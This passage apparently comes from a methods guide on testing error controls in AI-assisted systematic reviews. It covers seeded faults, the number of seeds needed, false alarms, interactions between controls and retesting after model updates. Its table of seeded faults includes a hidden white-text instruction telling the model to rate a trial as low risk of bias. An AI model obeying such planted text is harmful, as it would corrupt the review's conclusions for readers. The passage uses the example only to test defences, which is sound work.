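Shafqat and colleagues propose sending each task to the system that did best at it. They acknowledge that they haven't compared this with using one system throughout. That comparison matters because mistakes accumulate across tasks. If screening keeps 92% of the relevant documents and extraction gets 90% of their fields right, about 83% of the relevant information reaches the analysis correctly.

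The systems all acknowledged contradictions between sources, which is encouraging. However, Shafqat and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two experts' ratings of analysis and synthesis agreed. The benchmark also contained no planted faults, so it can't show whether any system would detect a retracted paper or a hidden instruction.

### Planting known faults

CESAR has the same gap. Its reviews may happen to include one retracted trial and no hidden instructions, and a team would then learn almost nothing about the controls for those faults, even from perfect results. To test a control, the team has to add *seeded faults*, which are known errors placed in the material on purpose.

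The team also needs sound items that resemble the seeded faults. A control that flags everything would catch every seeded fault, and the team can measure its false alarms only on sound items.

| Fault | Seed | Sound item that looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated reference | Real authors with a title they never wrote | A genuine conference abstract that the big databases omit |
| Unsupported claim | A claim about deaths that cites a result for repeat heart attacks | A claim that follows from two cited trials only when read together |
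| Superseded source | The imaginary 2014 guideline | The imaginary 1985 trial, in a question about hospitals that can't reopen arteries |
| Retracted source | A trial that a journal has retracted | A trial with only a correction |
| Source conflict | A summary that leaves out one of two conflicting trials | A summary that reports both and explains the difference |
| Missing context | A trial report without its table of deaths | The full report of a trial that never measured deaths |
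| Misleading document | White text telling the model to rate a trial as low risk of bias | A scan from 1985 with a harmless hidden text layer |
| Synthetic data | An invented trial with averages that its group sizes make impossible | A small real trial with unusual but possible averages |

The test then has six steps:

1. Copy the review's files and work only on the copy.
2. Have one person plant the faults, label each as a test case and record it in a key that nobody running the check can see.
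3. Run the whole system with the control switched on, then with it off. Repeat both several times, since a model's answers vary.
4. For each seed, record whether the control flagged it and whether it changed the final answer.
5. Count the sound items that the control flagged and the time people spent clearing them.
6. Delete the copy and use the key to confirm that no seed has reached the real review.

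The test needs a run without the control because some faults do no harm. Suppose a team plants 60 faults. Without the control, 24 of them affect the answer and the model ignores the other 36. With the control, six affect the answer. The control might have flagged 54 of the 60 faults, a catch rate of 90%, but it prevented only 18 of the 24 harmful errors, or 75%, so it evidently did worse on the harmful faults than on the harmless ones.

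Planting wrong suggestions on an extraction form would also test automation bias directly, which the extraction studies did not do. The checkers should know that the project will include such tests, but not when, because someone who knows that a form contains planted errors will read it more carefully than usual.

Artificial tests can be a poor guide to real use, as GPT-5.2's results on the two CiteAudit sets showed. Seeded faults should therefore copy faults that have occurred in real reviews, and the sound items should come from the team's own files. Seeding also can't show how common a fault is, which a team needs to know to predict what share of alarms will be false in ordinary use.

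### How many seeds are enough

If a control misses a share m of all faults, its chance of catching all n deliberately planted faults is (1 − m)^n. The same arithmetic applies to testing a search with known trials. A control that misses one fault in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted faults, so a perfect score on 20 doesn't rule out that miss rate.

| Seeds | Missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
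| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | About 14% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 124 | 2 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | About 1% |

The team has to choose the number of seeds before it starts. If it plans 59, the control misses one, and the team then adds another 34, the control has a second chance to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Testing each of the eight faults with 59 seeds would take 472 seeds, which is too many for most reviews. Several teams could share the work, and some controls need fewer seeds. A retraction lookup is ordinary software that treats every DOI the same way, so a few seeds of each kind (with a DOI, with only a PubMed number, with neither) will reveal most of its weaknesses. A model that checks whether a source supports a claim can fail in many more ways. The seeds also have to differ, because 59 versions of the same hidden sentence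 test little more than one version does.

Measuring how often a control raises false alarms requires a separate sample of sound items. If the control flags ten of 200 such items, its estimated false alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 9.0%.

Comparing two controls takes far more seeds. A team that tested each control on a separate set would need about 435 seeds per control to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that catches 90% of faults and one that catches 95%. Testing both on the same seeds reduces the number, because the team can look directly at the faults that only one caught.

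### Testing controls together

Six controls that each look acceptable can be unworkable as a group. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound items, and they do so independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.95^6 = 26%

In a review of 50 sound trials, the controls would wrongly flag about 13. If the same trials trigger several controls, the total will be lower, but the false flags will be concentrated on those trials. An old, small, unregistered trial from an obscure journal could fail the reference match, the recency check and the trustworthiness check even though nothing is wrong with it.

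One control can also weaken another. A filter that prefers recent sources might remove the beta-blocker trials from the 1980s, which found a benefit. The control for source conflict would then check only modern trials and understate the disagreement. Both controls would have worked as designed, but the reader would not learn that the benefit may depend on whether hospitals can reopen the artery.

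Similarly, software that strips hidden text from a scanned report may leave the model with an empty file.

Changing the order of the controls prevents some of these problems. The retraction check should come before the search for conflicts, so that nobody spends time explaining why a retracted trial disagrees with the others. The search for conflicts should come before any date filter.

Six controls can be on or off in 64 combinations, too many to test. Eight runs on the same seeded files give most of the useful information: one with every control on, one with every control off, and six that each switch off a different control. If the answer improves when a control is off, that control is interfering with something. If nothing changes, another control may be catching the same faults. Two controls that duplicate each other will each look useless while the other is running, so this result doesn't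 show that the team can drop both.

### What can spoil a test

The reference standard may be wrong, as some of the labels in ConflictBench were. Suppose a perfect tool extracts 1,000 fields, and the reference is wrong on 5% of them. The tool scores 95%, with an upper confidence limit of 96.2%. CESAR's rule for extraction sensitivity would drop the tool even though all its extractions were correct.

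Mistakes in the reference answers can also raise a tool's score if the tool makes the same mistakes. Someone should therefore check the paper wherever the tool and the reference differ, without knowing which answer is the tool's, and also check a sample of the fields where they agree. Seeded faults largely avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows the right answer.

Published reviews may be in a model's training data, so the model could recall which trials a Cochrane review included instead of assessing the trials. Shafqat and colleagues checked for this by comparing documents from before and after April 2025, the latest training cutoff among the three models.

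| Model | Extraction accuracy, older news items | Extraction accuracy, 27 newer ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3% | 85.2% |

They conclude that earlier exposure did not inflate the results. But they add that the newer items came mostly from major outlets with a uniform layout, which makes extraction easier. That could hide a real loss of accuracy on unfamiliar documents. The check covered only details such as titles and authors, while memory probably helps most in screening, where a published review contains the whole answer.

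CESAR largely avoids this because its teams are still updating their reviews. Models may have seen the earlier versions, though, so the new studies are the fairest test.

AI judges have their own error rates, and the two in Mohammadi's test disagreed widely about the same answers. If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the team can correct its total. Let q be the share of claims that the judge flags, d the share of faulty claims that it catches and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. Then

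true share of faulty claims = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 80% of faulty claims (d) and 5% of sound ones (f). It flags 20% of all claims without a control and 12% with it, so the control seems to remove 40% of the faults. After correction for the judge's errors, the shares of faulty claims are 20% and 9.3%, a reduction of 53%. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both runs, which may not be true because the faults that get past a control are usually subtle.

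The model that checks the claims should never also score the control. It would probably approve most of the errors it missed the first time, and the control would look almost perfect.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the model version, prompt and files used in the test. CESAR's ten repeat runs of each automated task all take place within a day, so they measure random variation but can't detect a change the developer makes a month later. Kitchenham and colleagues warn that developers sometimes make such changes without a new version number, so reviewers can't rely on announcements to learn of them.

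A team can keep a set of 20 seeds and run it every week. If the control normally catches 95% of them, the team might investigate whenever it misses four or more.

| True catch rate | Chance that the weekly check raises an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 95% (unchanged) | 2% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 70% | 89% |

The weekly check will usually reveal a collapse but not a small decline. The team should therefore repeat the full test after any announced update, after any change to the prompt or the other controls, and before the final analysis. It also needs to keep the seeds private, because a later model may have learned the answers if the seeds were on a public website.

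If the control fails a test, the team has to recheck everything the control has passed since the last successful test, because it doesn't know exactly when the control stopped working. That is a week's work if the team tests weekly, and possibly the whole review if it doesn't.
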